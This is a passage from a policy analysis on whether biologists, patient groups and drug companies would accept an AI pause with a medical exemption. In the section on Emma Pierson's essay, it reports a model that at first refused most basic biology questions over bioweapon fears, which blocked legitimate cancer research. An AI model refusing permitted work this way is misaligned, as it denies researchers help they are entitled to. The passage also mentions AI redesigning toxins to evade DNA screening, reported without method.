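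More than 90 protein designers, including the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, made a much weaker promise in March 2024, when they signed voluntary commitments on the use of AI. They agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They promised to assess the risks of their models and to avoid research likely to do more harm than good. The commitments did not forbid any particular model or experiment, and the signatories said the benefits of current protein design far outweighed the dangers.

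Signing required little change, since many large DNA suppliers already screened orders. Nobody checks compliance, so it is hard to know whether signatories have kept their commitments. Epoch AI found that only about 3% of biological AI models have documented safeguards, which suggests that such promises have not changed the field much. Screening also has gaps. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. Even after the suppliers updated their software, it missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

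In December 2024, 38 scientists went further, arguing in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, and that funders should refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses which normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

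Some of the authors had worked towards making mirror cells themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her project. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists appear to have held back so far, but their restraint has not been seriously tested, because a mirror bacterium is probably at least ten years away.

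The mirror life proposal is the closest of the three to an AI pause with an exemption. It would stop one dangerous end product but allow work on mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. As with AI, it is hard to decide where the exemption should end. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, could make these drugs in bulk but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Scientists disagree about whether to allow it, much as AI researchers disagree about a question-answering system that a short script can turn into an agent.

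More recently, over 100 researchers endorsed limits on the data used for biological AI, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The plan they endorsed would control certain infectious-disease data the way hospitals control sensitive health records, and it isn't meant to slow science.

So life scientists will sometimes accept limits on research to guard against dangers that nobody has yet seen. But in each case, specialists helped define the danger, and the restriction affected a small part of their work. An AI pause would restrict tools used throughout biology, and most of the experts calling for it work in other fields.

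### Grounds for opposition

On the day sponsors announced the Sanders–Casar bill, the virologist Angela Rasmussen replied to Gary Marcus's criticism of it, writing that people should "ban banning things based on hypothetical risks" and deal with the real ones. Marcus quoted her to support his complaint that the bill neglects current harms.

Rasmussen is only one virologist, and she was commenting on a bill whose published summary contains no medical exemption. But other virologists may share her impatience, since governments have twice suspended parts of their field over accidents that might happen. An exemption would make the ban do less harm to medicine, but it would not answer her objection, because the ban would still be based on a danger she considers hypothetical.

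Other researchers may object because they expect a great deal from AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists enrolled in OpenAI's plan for academic researchers. Of those who also answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. About half of the 251 survey respondents thought some discoveries would come three to six years earlier with AI than without it (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*).

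These people had chosen to join an AI company's programme, so they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. About 45% also said that time spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. And they were comparing AI with no AI, whereas a pause that left current models running would take away only the benefits that depend on better models.

General models are already so useful in biology that researchers would find a strict exemption hard to accept. Pannu (2025) told the House of Representatives that leading language models hold more biological knowledge than any individual and that some now score higher than expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge. That test result is also a reason to worry about misuse. Researchers who use scientific agents such as Robin or Kosmos would lose even more under a strict exemption.

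Opposition may also grow over time. In the Springer Nature survey, about 48% of researchers with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and improve papers, compared with about 34% of those with at least 20 years. As these newer researchers take over laboratories, more lab leaders will have learned to work with general models.

### Terms that would decide their support

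Continued access to existing general models probably matters most. The table shows what would happen to four imaginary researchers. The last column assumes that the law also lets people keep running general models from before the pause, including as agents.

| Researcher's main AI tool | Exemption alone | Exemption plus existing general models |
|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure model | Keeps it and gets better versions | The same |
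| A large genome model | Keeps it, with checks against misuse | The same |
| A chatbot that writes analysis code | Loses it | Keeps today's version |
| An agent that analyses data overnight | Loses it | Keeps today's version |

As drafted, MIRI's treaty would give researchers this access, but the Sanders–Casar bill might not. Access would also have to remain affordable. Only 11% of the researchers in the Springer Nature survey had institutional funding for their main AI tool, and most used free tools or paid for one themselves. If companies stopped offering old models cheaply during a pause, scientists could lose access even if it remained legal.

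This access would weaken the pause, because existing models can help automate AI research. One compromise would be to let universities and hospitals use the models for biology through monitored services that block work on AI development. This would require researchers to accept some monitoring and regulators to accept that a few users would get around it.

The second term is freedom from project-by-project licensing. The gain-of-function pause affected 21 projects at first, few enough for officials to examine individually. Far more projects use AI. Trišović and colleagues estimate that scientists customised foundation models for 20,700 papers in 2023. If only 5% of those papers had needed approval, regulators would have had more than 1,000 cases, or about four every working day.

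A rule for whole classes of model would avoid most of this work. Marcus recommends Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would allow narrow tools to continue, along with systems well below the frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. Developers of more capable, general and autonomous systems would have to convince an independent authority that they could control them. A biologist with a narrow model would then need no licence. Scientist AI would probably need one, but its developer could apply once so that each laboratory wouldn't have to.

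Some narrow models, such as those that can design viruses, would still need checks against misuse. Biologists would probably accept these checks more readily if other biologists helped to run them, because many academics prefer rules made within academia. But the riskiest models would need outside inspectors too, because a university has an interest in approving its own staff's work.

Laboratory funding could win support for a pause from researchers who care little about AI policy. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and Ithaka S+R warns that universities could not replace federal funding for long. A pause that came with grants for experiments would help with both problems. The grants should be in the same law as the pause, since researchers would have little reason to trust a promise of later funding.

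Finally, researchers would want a fixed date for reviewing the rules on scientific models. Flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause that lasted a year. A biologist asked to accept a pause with no end date could therefore reasonably insist that any licence requirement for narrow models expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

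## Would patient groups accept a pause with an exemption?

Patient groups have often won faster access to drugs, usually by campaigning for a particular treatment that already existed. An AI pause would mostly delay treatments that nobody has discovered yet, so many groups would probably stay out of the debate if the exemption looked credible. They could quickly join it if the rules delayed a promising drug that patients knew by name.

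### How patients sped up drug approval

AIDS activists created the modern model of patient campaigning. They founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) in New York in March 1987, when the FDA was about to approve AZT, the first drug against HIV. Many people with AIDS had only a year or two to live and wanted the experimental drugs that might come next. On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them. The protesters demanded quicker approval, access to drugs still in testing, and an end to trials that gave dying people a placebo.

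Later that month, the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after phase 2. The protest was not the only cause, because a White House task force on deregulation had asked for such rules that summer. Activists had more influence on the next reform. Jim Eigo of ACT UP proposed a "parallel track" to supply experimental drugs to people who could not join a trial, and Anthony Fauci, who led federal AIDS research, endorsed it in June 1989. More than 20,000 people got the drug ddI outside trials before the FDA approved it in 1991.

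In December 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as the number of immune cells in the blood. The company must then run trials to confirm that patients benefit. Saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor for HIV, reached patients this way in 1995. Drug combinations that included protease inhibitors helped cut US AIDS deaths by nearly half between 1996 and 1997.

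In 1993 a European trial called Concorde found that starting AZT early raised immune cell counts but did not help people with HIV live longer. The next year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA to hold back saquinavir, another HIV drug, until its maker had run a much larger trial. Other activists were furious, but the episode shows that patients may accept a delay if they learn which drugs work. Under an AI pause, they would be waiting for better evidence that developers can control AI, which is a less personal benefit.

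The 2018 federal right-to-try law lets people with life-threatening illnesses ask a company for a drug that has passed phase 1, without the FDA's permission. The FDA already allowed about 99% of such requests, and dozens of patient organisations opposed the bill because it removed a safety check. Companies can still refuse, and few patients have used the law. Its supporters had removed the most visible obstacle, but companies had blocked access more often than the FDA. Campaigners could likewise blame an AI pause for delays caused by slow trials or insurers.

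### Three drugs approved on weak evidence

Faster approval has also given patients drugs that did little or nothing for them.

| Drug and disease | Evidence at approval | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen (2016), for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | A main trial of 12 boys; in another small study, the muscle protein they lack rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level | European regulators refused it in 2018; in 2025 a trial of two similar drugs from the same company missed its main goal |
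| Aducanumab (2021), for Alzheimer's disease | Two large trials, both stopped early as likely failures; a later analysis found 22% slower decline at the high dose in one and no benefit in the other | Medicare limited coverage to patients in trials; Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 |
| Relyvrio (2022), for ALS | One 24-week trial of 137 people, in which patients on the drug lost physical function more slowly | A 48-week trial of 664 people found no benefit; Amylyx withdrew the drug in 2024 |

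The FDA's outside advisers voted against each drug at least once. At the eteplirsen hearing, boys with Duchenne and their parents pleaded for approval. The advisers narrowly voted no, but the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled her reviewers and approved it. Ten of the 11 advisers on aducanumab said its one positive trial wasn't enough evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. About 40% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or bleeding, usually without symptoms.

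ALS campaigners gathered tens of thousands of signatures in support of the drug Relyvrio. The FDA's advisers voted 6–4 against it, then 7–2 in favour six months later, after the company said it would withdraw the drug if the next trial failed. The trial did fail, and the company withdrew the drug.

The ALS campaigners had a reasonable case. Most people with ALS die within two to five years of their first symptoms, so a fairly safe drug that might work is worth trying, even if it later proves useless. But people who took Relyvrio risked mainly their own health and money, whereas a patient who wants superintelligence sooner is asking everyone else to share the risk.

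### Whether a pause would provoke a campaign

Each of these campaigns had a named disease, a treatment that patients could point to and an obstacle they could identify. A pause would be such an obstacle, and AI companies are already naming a disease. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei told investors in November 2026 that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a German politician and former health minister, called that timeline impossible.

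If AI is paused, nobody can name the drug that a better AI would have found or the people it would have saved. Even the stem cell campaigners had cells to show the public. A pause therefore gives patient groups less to campaign about than the FDA's decisions did, although many more lives could be at stake.

With an exemption, supporters of the pause could point to medical AI projects that were still going ahead, and might win over some people who dislike a slowdown. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) calls for AI to shift from self-improvement to curing cancer. Despite its title, the column's aim is close to that of a pause with an exemption.

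But an exemption could also provoke the campaign it was meant to prevent. Suppose a company's scientific agent has found a promising compound for ALS and is planning the next tests when a regulator orders it to stop. Patients could then blame a particular official for holding up a possible treatment for their disease. Under MIRI's draft treaty, that official might even work for a foreign government.

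Exempting whole classes of models would make such disputes rarer. Legislators could also let a team with a promising compound finish its work under supervision and require the regulator to decide urgent cases within weeks.

### What patient organisations have said about AI

Patient organisations have mostly discussed how doctors, hospitals and insurers use AI. The National Health Council (2025), whose members include America's leading patient organisations, told Congress that AI could improve diagnosis and speed up research. It asked for careful, continuous oversight and faster coverage of new technology, and warned that insurers might use AI to automate refusals to pay. It took no position in that statement on how fast companies should develop frontier models.

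The best survey evidence comes from the European Patients' Forum, an umbrella group of patient organisations. For *What do patients think about AI in healthcare?* (2026), it collected 874 responses in 2025 through its members and other contacts. Nearly all respondents thought AI could benefit healthcare, but 39% had little or no confidence in how people were using it. If an AI and a doctor disagreed about a diagnosis or treatment, only 3% would side with the AI because of its accuracy.

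These patients did not put new medicines first:

| Benefit of AI | Share who chose it | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| More personalised care from professionals | 65% | Depends on the tool |
| Faster and more accurate diagnosis | 63% | Mostly continues, because narrow models can read scans and tests |
| Help with managing one's own illness | 62% | Reminders continue; general chatbots do not |
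| Research and new medicines | 58% | Continues with narrow and non-agentic models |

The differences are small, and the respondents may not represent patients in general. But the survey suggests that a promise to protect drug discovery would cover only part of what patients want from AI.

Some families already rely on general chatbots. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) reports that carers use them for administrative work (referrals, scheduling and forms). Others are building tools that explain a diagnosis or match a tumour's genes to possible therapies, although regulators have not cleared them. Like many biomedical researchers, these families would lose their chatbots under a strict exemption.

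Other patients would hardly miss chatbots. In *Come With Me If You Want To Live*, the cancer patient advocate Matthew Zachary (2026) calls AI extraordinary when it is used to discover drugs or read pathology samples, but mocks the rush to sell chatbots to cancer patients. "Desperation can drive adoption without creating trust," he writes. He is discussing products rather than a pause, but the AI he praises is largely the kind an exemption would protect.

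Many organisations also want a say in the rules. The National Health Council complained that none of the witnesses scheduled for the congressional hearing directly represented patients. Responding to a World Health Organization (WHO) plan for AI in health, the European ME Alliance's *Patient Advocacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar demand for people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, a poorly understood illness. In November the European Patients' Forum (2026) called for meaningful patient involvement in the WHO's plans. Legislators could give patients seats on the body that decides what the exemption covers.

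### Drug-company money

Drug companies pay for much of this advocacy, though the share varies by group. More than half of American patient groups receive money from life-science companies, according to a government report cited in EMARKETER's *US pharma reputation slides among patient groups*. An older database from KFF Health News identified 15 groups that got at least 20% of their revenue from drug companies, and some got more than half.

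*Drug firms finance Europe's patient groups with multi-million donations* (Matthews, Rico and Buzzoni, 2024) reports that 33 companies gave €110 million to more than 3,000 European patient groups in 2022. That averages less than €37,000 per group, but among 13 of the best-funded groups, three got over 90% of their annual income from drug companies and six got more than half. The European Patients' Forum got two-thirds of its income from industry, although no private funder supplied more than 5% of its budget.

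Groups with industry money often take the industry's side. *Patient Groups, Big Pharma & Medicare Price Negotiation* (Knievel and Claypool, 2026) reports that at least 54 of the 74 organisations that signed a letter supporting a bill to delay Medicare's negotiation of some drug prices had financial ties or partnerships with drug companies. Public Citizen, the consumer group that published the analysis, opposes the bill, and the ties do not prove that money changed anyone's mind. But KFF Health News' *The Health 202* reports that the American Diabetes Association received $26.4 million from drug companies and still supported price negotiation, which several of those companies sued to stop.

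Drug companies tend to fund patient groups in areas where they have products. Matthews and colleagues found that a significant share of the money went to groups for chronic or rare diseases and for areas where companies had new or expensive treatments. A drug that hasn't been invented has no manufacturer to fund a campaign for it. AI companies could fund patient groups instead, so groups that comment on a pause should disclose money from AI companies as well as drug companies.

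### Patients and relatives on both sides

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would benefit personally from a cure for cancer, but she finds herself hoping for delays in the AI that Amodei says could provide one. She carries a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer to one in four by the age of 40, and surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before The Atlantic published her essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in June 2026. Amodei was her mentor when she was a student and he worked on early cancer detection.

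Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, partly because experiments and trials are slow. She also thinks scientists have not yet made full use of existing systems such as AlphaFold. She would welcome more powerful AI if a cure were its only result, but she believes society is unprepared for its other effects.

One of her examples is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. The company at first blocked most basic biology questions because it feared that someone might use the model to make biological weapons. This left the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Supporters of an exemption could cite this case to argue for separate biological models with vetted users. Those models would still need controls on dangerous work, but cancer researchers would not have to share them with the general public.

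One objection to Pierson's essay is that she can wait more easily than someone whose cancer has already spread. She has had preventive surgery, and frequent screening might catch a tumour early. A person with no treatments left has no comparable way to survive the wait. And if Amodei is right that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%, a long delay would lead to many preventable deaths even if Pierson stayed healthy.

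Some people who have lost relatives share her view. In a comment on Kelsey Piper's essay for Planned Obsolescence, one reader recalled thinking about the question while his wife was dying. He still favoured caution, even though people like her would miss the benefits. Piper wrote that faster AI might be the best chance for her grandparents, then in their nineties, to live more than a few more years. The physician Emilia Javorsky, interviewed in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, lost her father to cancer and rejects the promise that superintelligence will cure it. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

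On the other side, Josh Cason asked in 2023 what a moratorium offered people too ill to wait. Many dying patients feel that urgency about their own treatment. In *More isn't always better* (2024), the writer Jake Seliger described arranging extra radiation while taking an experimental drug, in the hope of eliminating the tumours in his neck. His subtitle called over-treatment a downside of such determination, and he died the following month. Seliger had also criticised the FDA for keeping new cancer drugs from dying patients. His essay is about a risk he chose for himself, not about a pause, although someone in his position might oppose one.

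These few people are not a representative sample of patients. Most of them write for a living or follow debates about AI, and people with months to live rarely have time to comment on AI policy.

### Months to live or decades at risk

The cost of a pause to a patient depends on how long they can expect to live. If a patient's yearly risk of dying stays constant, then

chance of living to see the cure = 0.5^(years until the cure / median survival)

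Median survival is the time by which half of the people in the patient's position have died. In the earlier example, a drug would reach patients in 9 years without a pause and in 10.5 years with a three-year pause. With the exemption, it would arrive after about 10 years in the middle case.

| Median survival | No pause | Pause with exemption | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
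| 5 years | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| 20 years | 73% | 71% | 69% |

People with a year to live lose almost nothing in this example, because the drug would come too late for nearly all of them even without a pause. Their best hope is a drug already in trials, which a pause would not stop. They would gain more from easier access to those trials than from any rule about AI.

A pause does the most harm to patients who could live long enough to get a new drug but might miss it if it were delayed. Without the exemption, a pause cuts their chance of reaching the cure by about 5 percentage points, and the exemption restores roughly a third of that. Many people with ALS, Duchenne or early Alzheimer's are in this group. They and their families also ran the campaigns for Relyvrio, eteplirsen and aducanumab, so supporters of a pause should talk to their organisations first.

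The result changes if AI could deliver a cure almost at once. If a pause delayed a cure from one year away to two and a half, a patient with a median survival of one year would have an 18% chance of living to receive it, down from 50%. In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, where treatments work from the day of launch, someone with one year left could accept a 99.9% risk of catastrophe for a chance at 1,400 years of life. A dying patient's reason to oppose a pause therefore depends on whether AI can deliver a cure without years of trials.

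People at future risk, such as Pierson, can wait longer and have more ordinary years to lose if a launch goes wrong. Many also benefit from screening, where narrow models already help. They are probably the easiest patients to persuade, though a parent may care more about a sick child's prognosis than their own.

### What to ask patients

Yudkowsky and Soares complained that nobody had asked the sick and dying, their families or their fellow citizens about the gamble. The European Patients' Forum did not ask about the speed of AI development in its survey, so the hopeful answers about healthcare cannot settle whether patients would accept a pause with an exemption.

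A useful poll would include both sides of the trade-off. Researchers could ask patients whether they would support a three-year pause that delayed new drugs for their illness by a year but cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points. The delay and risk figures would vary between respondents, and some would see a version without the exemption. The researchers would record each person's prognosis and question relatives separately.

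A sample as large as the Forum's, divided equally into three prognosis groups, would put about 290 people in each. With random sampling, the margin of error for each group would be about six percentage points, small enough to detect a large difference in opinion between people with months to live and people at future risk. The poll should also ask whether respondents believe AI will produce a cure in their lifetime, since many who oppose a pause may change their minds if they learn how long trials take.

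## Where do pharmaceutical companies' interests lie?

An AI pause would freeze the general models and agents that drug companies buy from frontier developers, but the exemption would protect the narrow models they train or license to predict how molecules behave. No large drug company or industry association appears to have taken a public position on a pause or on the Sanders–Casar bill. Given their interests, most large drug companies would probably stay neutral if a pause let them keep today's general models, and oppose it if it took those models away.

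### Narrow models and the data behind them

Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Demis Hassabis founded in 2021 and Alphabet still funds, has attracted some of the largest investments. Taylor (2026) reports in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round* that the company's $5 billion round in November was its second multibillion-dollar financing in six months.

Drug companies themselves have committed far less. In its 2024 agreement with Isomorphic, Eli Lilly promised $45 million upfront in cash and up to $1.7 billion more if the work met agreed milestones, according to Fortune (2024). The upfront payment was less than 3% of the possible total, excluding royalties. Isomorphic Labs (2024) valued this deal and a similar one with Novartis at up to nearly $3 billion combined.

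The division of work in Isomorphic's newer partnerships mostly suits the exemption. Under the Johnson & Johnson deal that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in January, Isomorphic makes predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and develops the drugs. Merck signed a deal for a cancer target two days after the November funding round. Merck will supply data for Isomorphic's software and handle everything from animal tests to sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026).

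In its funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it combines its prediction models with "proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. The exemption would cover the models but leave the agents subject to the pause. The company did not say in the announcement how much worse the models would be without the agents.

Lilly has also built its own narrow models. Its TuneLab platform opened with 18 models, including ones that predict the properties of small molecules, and selected biotechnology companies can use them free, according to Drug Discovery News. In return, the companies contribute training data. Lilly estimates that it spent more than $1 billion obtaining the data behind the first models, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*.

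TuneLab uses federated learning to keep that data private. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The platform merges these changes to improve the shared model. MIRI's draft treaty would require inspections of training data for medium-sized runs. Such inspections would undermine this arrangement, but TuneLab's models are probably too small to trigger them.

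Lilly's other large project is harder to classify. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the two companies would jointly invest up to $1 billion over five years in a new laboratory, covering staff, infrastructure and computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026) notes that the companies did not explain the financial terms. Even if Lilly paid the full $1 billion, it would spend an average of $200 million a year, less than 2% of the roughly $11 billion it spent on research and development in 2024.

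The laboratory will connect Lilly's "agentic wet labs" to its computer models with a "scientist in the loop", according to HealthTech's *NVIDIA and Lilly Announce Co-Innovation AI Lab to Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2026). Whether the exemption covered this system would depend on how many experiments it could run before a scientist had to approve the next one.

### Contracts for general models and agents

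Large drug companies have quickly adopted general models across their businesses. In May 2026, Reuters reported that Bristol Myers Squibb would give more than 30,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, plans to use Anthropic's research software, Claude Science, in drug development (Jensen 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*). OpenAI has agreements with Novo Nordisk, Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi, Pharmaceutical Technology reports. The companies do not appear to have published these contracts' prices.

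Much of this work takes place outside the laboratory. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* describes how six organisations have used Claude. Bristol Myers Squibb uses it to analyse trial plans and estimate a trial's chance of success. Enveda, a biotechnology company, uses it to check manufacturing records and draft regulatory documents. At Divergence Labs, which is developing a treatment for food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month with little human direction.

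Only the last of these clearly needs an agent, but all three run on a general model. A strict exemption would therefore exclude all three, at least until a general non-agentic system could take over the first two.

| Project | Money disclosed | Exemption alone | Exemption plus today's general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilly's TuneLab | Over $1 billion for the underlying data | Continues and can improve | The same |
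| Isomorphic's drug-design software | $7.1 billion raised in 2026 | Models continue, agents stop | Models improve, agents stay at today's level |
| Lilly–Nvidia laboratory | Up to $1 billion over five years | Predictions continue, agents stop | Predictions improve, agents stay at today's level |
| Claude at Bristol Myers Squibb | No public price | Stops | Stays at today's level |

Drug company executives are hopeful about general models but more cautious than some AI developers. According to MedCity News (2026), Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan estimated that systems like Claude Science could cut the time to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight and double the success rate to 16%. He also said the problem of choosing the right biological target remains largely unsolved. Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, warned against promising that AI will cure cancer "in our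 lifetime".

According to MedCity News, Narasimhan thinks about 60% of the timeline consists of waiting for experiments in cells, animals and people, which AI cannot remove. That is 7.2 of the 12 years, so his forecast already assumes that AI eliminates nearly all the time it could save. If tools like today's Claude Science can save that time, Novartis would lose little of the expected gain under a pause that left them in use, but it would lose much more if he was counting on future versions.

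### What the industry has asked of regulators

The drug industry already benefits from a scientific exemption in the EU AI Act, which does not apply to AI built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. In April 2024 EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, argued that this exemption covers AI tools used only to research and develop medicines. It added that even if regulators disagreed, most of those tools would not count as high-risk under the Act.

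EFPIA's interpretation is broader than the law because it refers to how companies *use* a tool. The Act's exclusion, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, covers only systems "specifically developed" for research. Claude was not developed specifically for research, even if a chemist uses it for nothing else. By November 2025, EFPIA's *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025) had asked regulators to clarify the exclusion, including whether companies could use AI products in clinical trials before those products had the EU's CE safety marking. It also wanted regulators to oversee AI through existing rules for medicines.

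The European exclusion depends on an AI's purpose, so an agent that a company built only to discover drugs would escape the AI Act. The same agent would fall under a pause that exempted only non-agentic AI. Drug companies would therefore probably lobby for the pause to use the European test instead. Supporters of a pause should resist, because a purpose test would let a developer keep improving a powerful agent by training it as a drug researcher, even if its skills also helped it to automate AI research.

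In the United States, industry groups have also tried to keep early research outside regulation. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI does not cover drug discovery or internal efficiency, RAPS reports. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the responses. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, asked the FDA to state that it has no authority over AI that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. BIO, the biotechnology industry's association, supported leaving out discovery and wanted no extra paperwork for low-risk models. Under a pause, a new regulator might oversee the same research.

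PhRMA and BIO have both treated autonomy as relevant to regulation. PhRMA told the FDA that AI models differ in how independently they operate and that its guidance should not apply to all of them in the same way. When the FDA proposed a pilot programme for AI in early trials in 2026, BIO asked how it would separate AI that advises a person from AI that makes decisions alone. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that PhRMA's concerns included protecting trade secrets. The industry could probably work with a rule based on agency if the rule was clear and inspections did not expose company data.

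Companies were still waiting for settled American rules on AI in 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page continued to call the 2025 guidance a draft, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Companies may be wary of a second regulator while the FDA's own rules are unsettled.

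The closest thing to an industry response to a pause is an objection by LifeFactFuture, a Finnish life-science consortium, to the EU's draft Annex 22, which would keep generative AI out of critical steps in drug manufacturing. *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22* opposes "categorical bans" and warns that the rules would put European companies at a disadvantage to American ones. American drug companies could make the same complaint about a pause that did not bind China.

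### Large drug makers

Pharmaceutical companies have not stated a position on a pause, so any account of how they would react is inferred from their interests. Large drug makers have a commercial reason to tolerate one. If general models stopped improving, specialised models would become relatively more important, and those models need data that drug companies own. Companies such as Lilly and Merck could then charge more for that data.

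A pause would also slow AI companies that have begun to compete with pharmaceutical companies. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, reports that Anthropic bought two small biotechnology companies in 2026, one for a reported $400 million in stock, and that OpenAI bought a platform for coordinating drug programmes. An investor she quotes expects a frontier AI company to buy a whole drug company in 2027.

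The second reason is weaker than it looks, because new competitors still have to run trials. Anthropic says the earliest its first drug could be ready for human testing is the end of 2028. If trials and approval took the usual seven years or so, the drug would reach patients around 2036. For now, AI developers matter to large drug makers mainly as suppliers. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, plans to expand its work with Anthropic in 2027.

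Delay would also hurt the companies less than it would hurt patients. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing. If a company files at the start of Narasimhan's 12-year timeline, it has eight years of protected sales left after approval, compared with 13 or 12 if approval takes seven or eight years. But US law can restore up to five years lost to testing and review, as long as protection after approval does not exceed 14 years. With the full extension, the slower drug could have 13 years of protection and the faster one 14. The company would still prefer to earn the money sooner and spend less on development, but it would lose little market share in a pause that also slowed its rivals.

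Large drug makers therefore have no strong reason to campaign for a pause, and would have little reason to fight one that let them keep their current tools. But they would probably oppose a strict exemption, even if every narrow model stayed legal, because removing software that 30,000 employees use would disrupt trials, factories and offices at once.

### AI-native biotechnology companies

Companies founded to discover drugs with AI have more at stake, and their interests conflict. Some sell specialised models. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that Genesis will train a large model on the drug company Incyte's experimental data and could earn more than $232 million for each drug programme. Ellis-Taitt thinks such specialists have only a short time to prove that they offer something frontier developers cannot build or buy. A pause on general models would give them more time.

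These specialists would care more about compute limits than Lilly does, because the largest biology models already exceed MIRI's limit. A specialist that could not train its next model would gain little from the exemption.

Other young companies depend on general agents. Under a strict exemption, Divergence Labs would lose the system that generated its antibody designs, and a small team cannot easily hire enough people to replace it. Such companies would probably oppose the exemption more strongly than a large drug maker would, though they have much less money for lobbying.

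Isomorphic's funding is mildly encouraging for the exemption. The low estimate of how much medical progress an exemption could preserve was based on the assumption that investors would lose interest in AI during a pause. Isomorphic's investors put $5 billion into a company that makes only medicines, so at least some would probably keep funding specialised AI. However, they invested when Isomorphic was free to improve its agents, and might have invested less if it had not been.

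### AI developers with drug businesses

Anthropic and OpenAI would lose the most under a halt, because it would stop development of their main products. Medical work allowed under the exemption could not soon replace the income from those products. The exemption also would not protect much of the medical work they do now. For example, the founder of Mithril Medicine, one of the companies Anthropic bought, ran it alone and used Claude, a general model, as an agent to coordinate contracts and experiments with 11 outside laboratories.

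AI companies with drug programmes can make a stronger form of the opportunity-cost objection, because they can point to particular treatments that a pause would delay. Anthropic's October update, *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), reports that the company has started work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Ellis-Taitt notes that Anthropic listed the potential to discover cures first among AI's benefits in its filing to sell shares to the public.

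Alphabet is in a different position because it owns Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and has a large stake in Isomorphic. It could move staff and computing power from DeepMind to Isomorphic and keep improving medical models under the exemption. That would reduce its losses from a halt, but probably not enough to make Alphabet support one, since general AI matters to far more of its business than medical AI does.

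Anthropic already loosens safety restrictions on its strongest models for trusted institutions doing legitimate biology. During a pause, drug companies could use existing models through the same kind of monitored service as universities and hospitals. Drug companies would keep their tools while still providing some income to AI developers.

### Terms that would change their positions

| Group | Ally | Neutral | Opponent |
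|---|---|---|---|
| Large drug makers | Lasting access to today's general models, plus faster trial rules in the same law | Access to those models and strict protection for trade secrets | Loss of chatbots and agents, or inspectors who can copy company data |
| Biotechnology companies with their own narrow models | Room to train larger biological models, and public money for new data | One approval for a whole class of models | A low compute limit, or a licence for each project |
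| Biotechnology companies that rely on general agents | Unlikely | Affordable access to today's agents | An exemption that removes agents at once |
| AI developers with drug businesses | A paced slowdown that binds every serious rival | A short halt with a clear end, and income from existing models | An open-ended halt, especially in one country |

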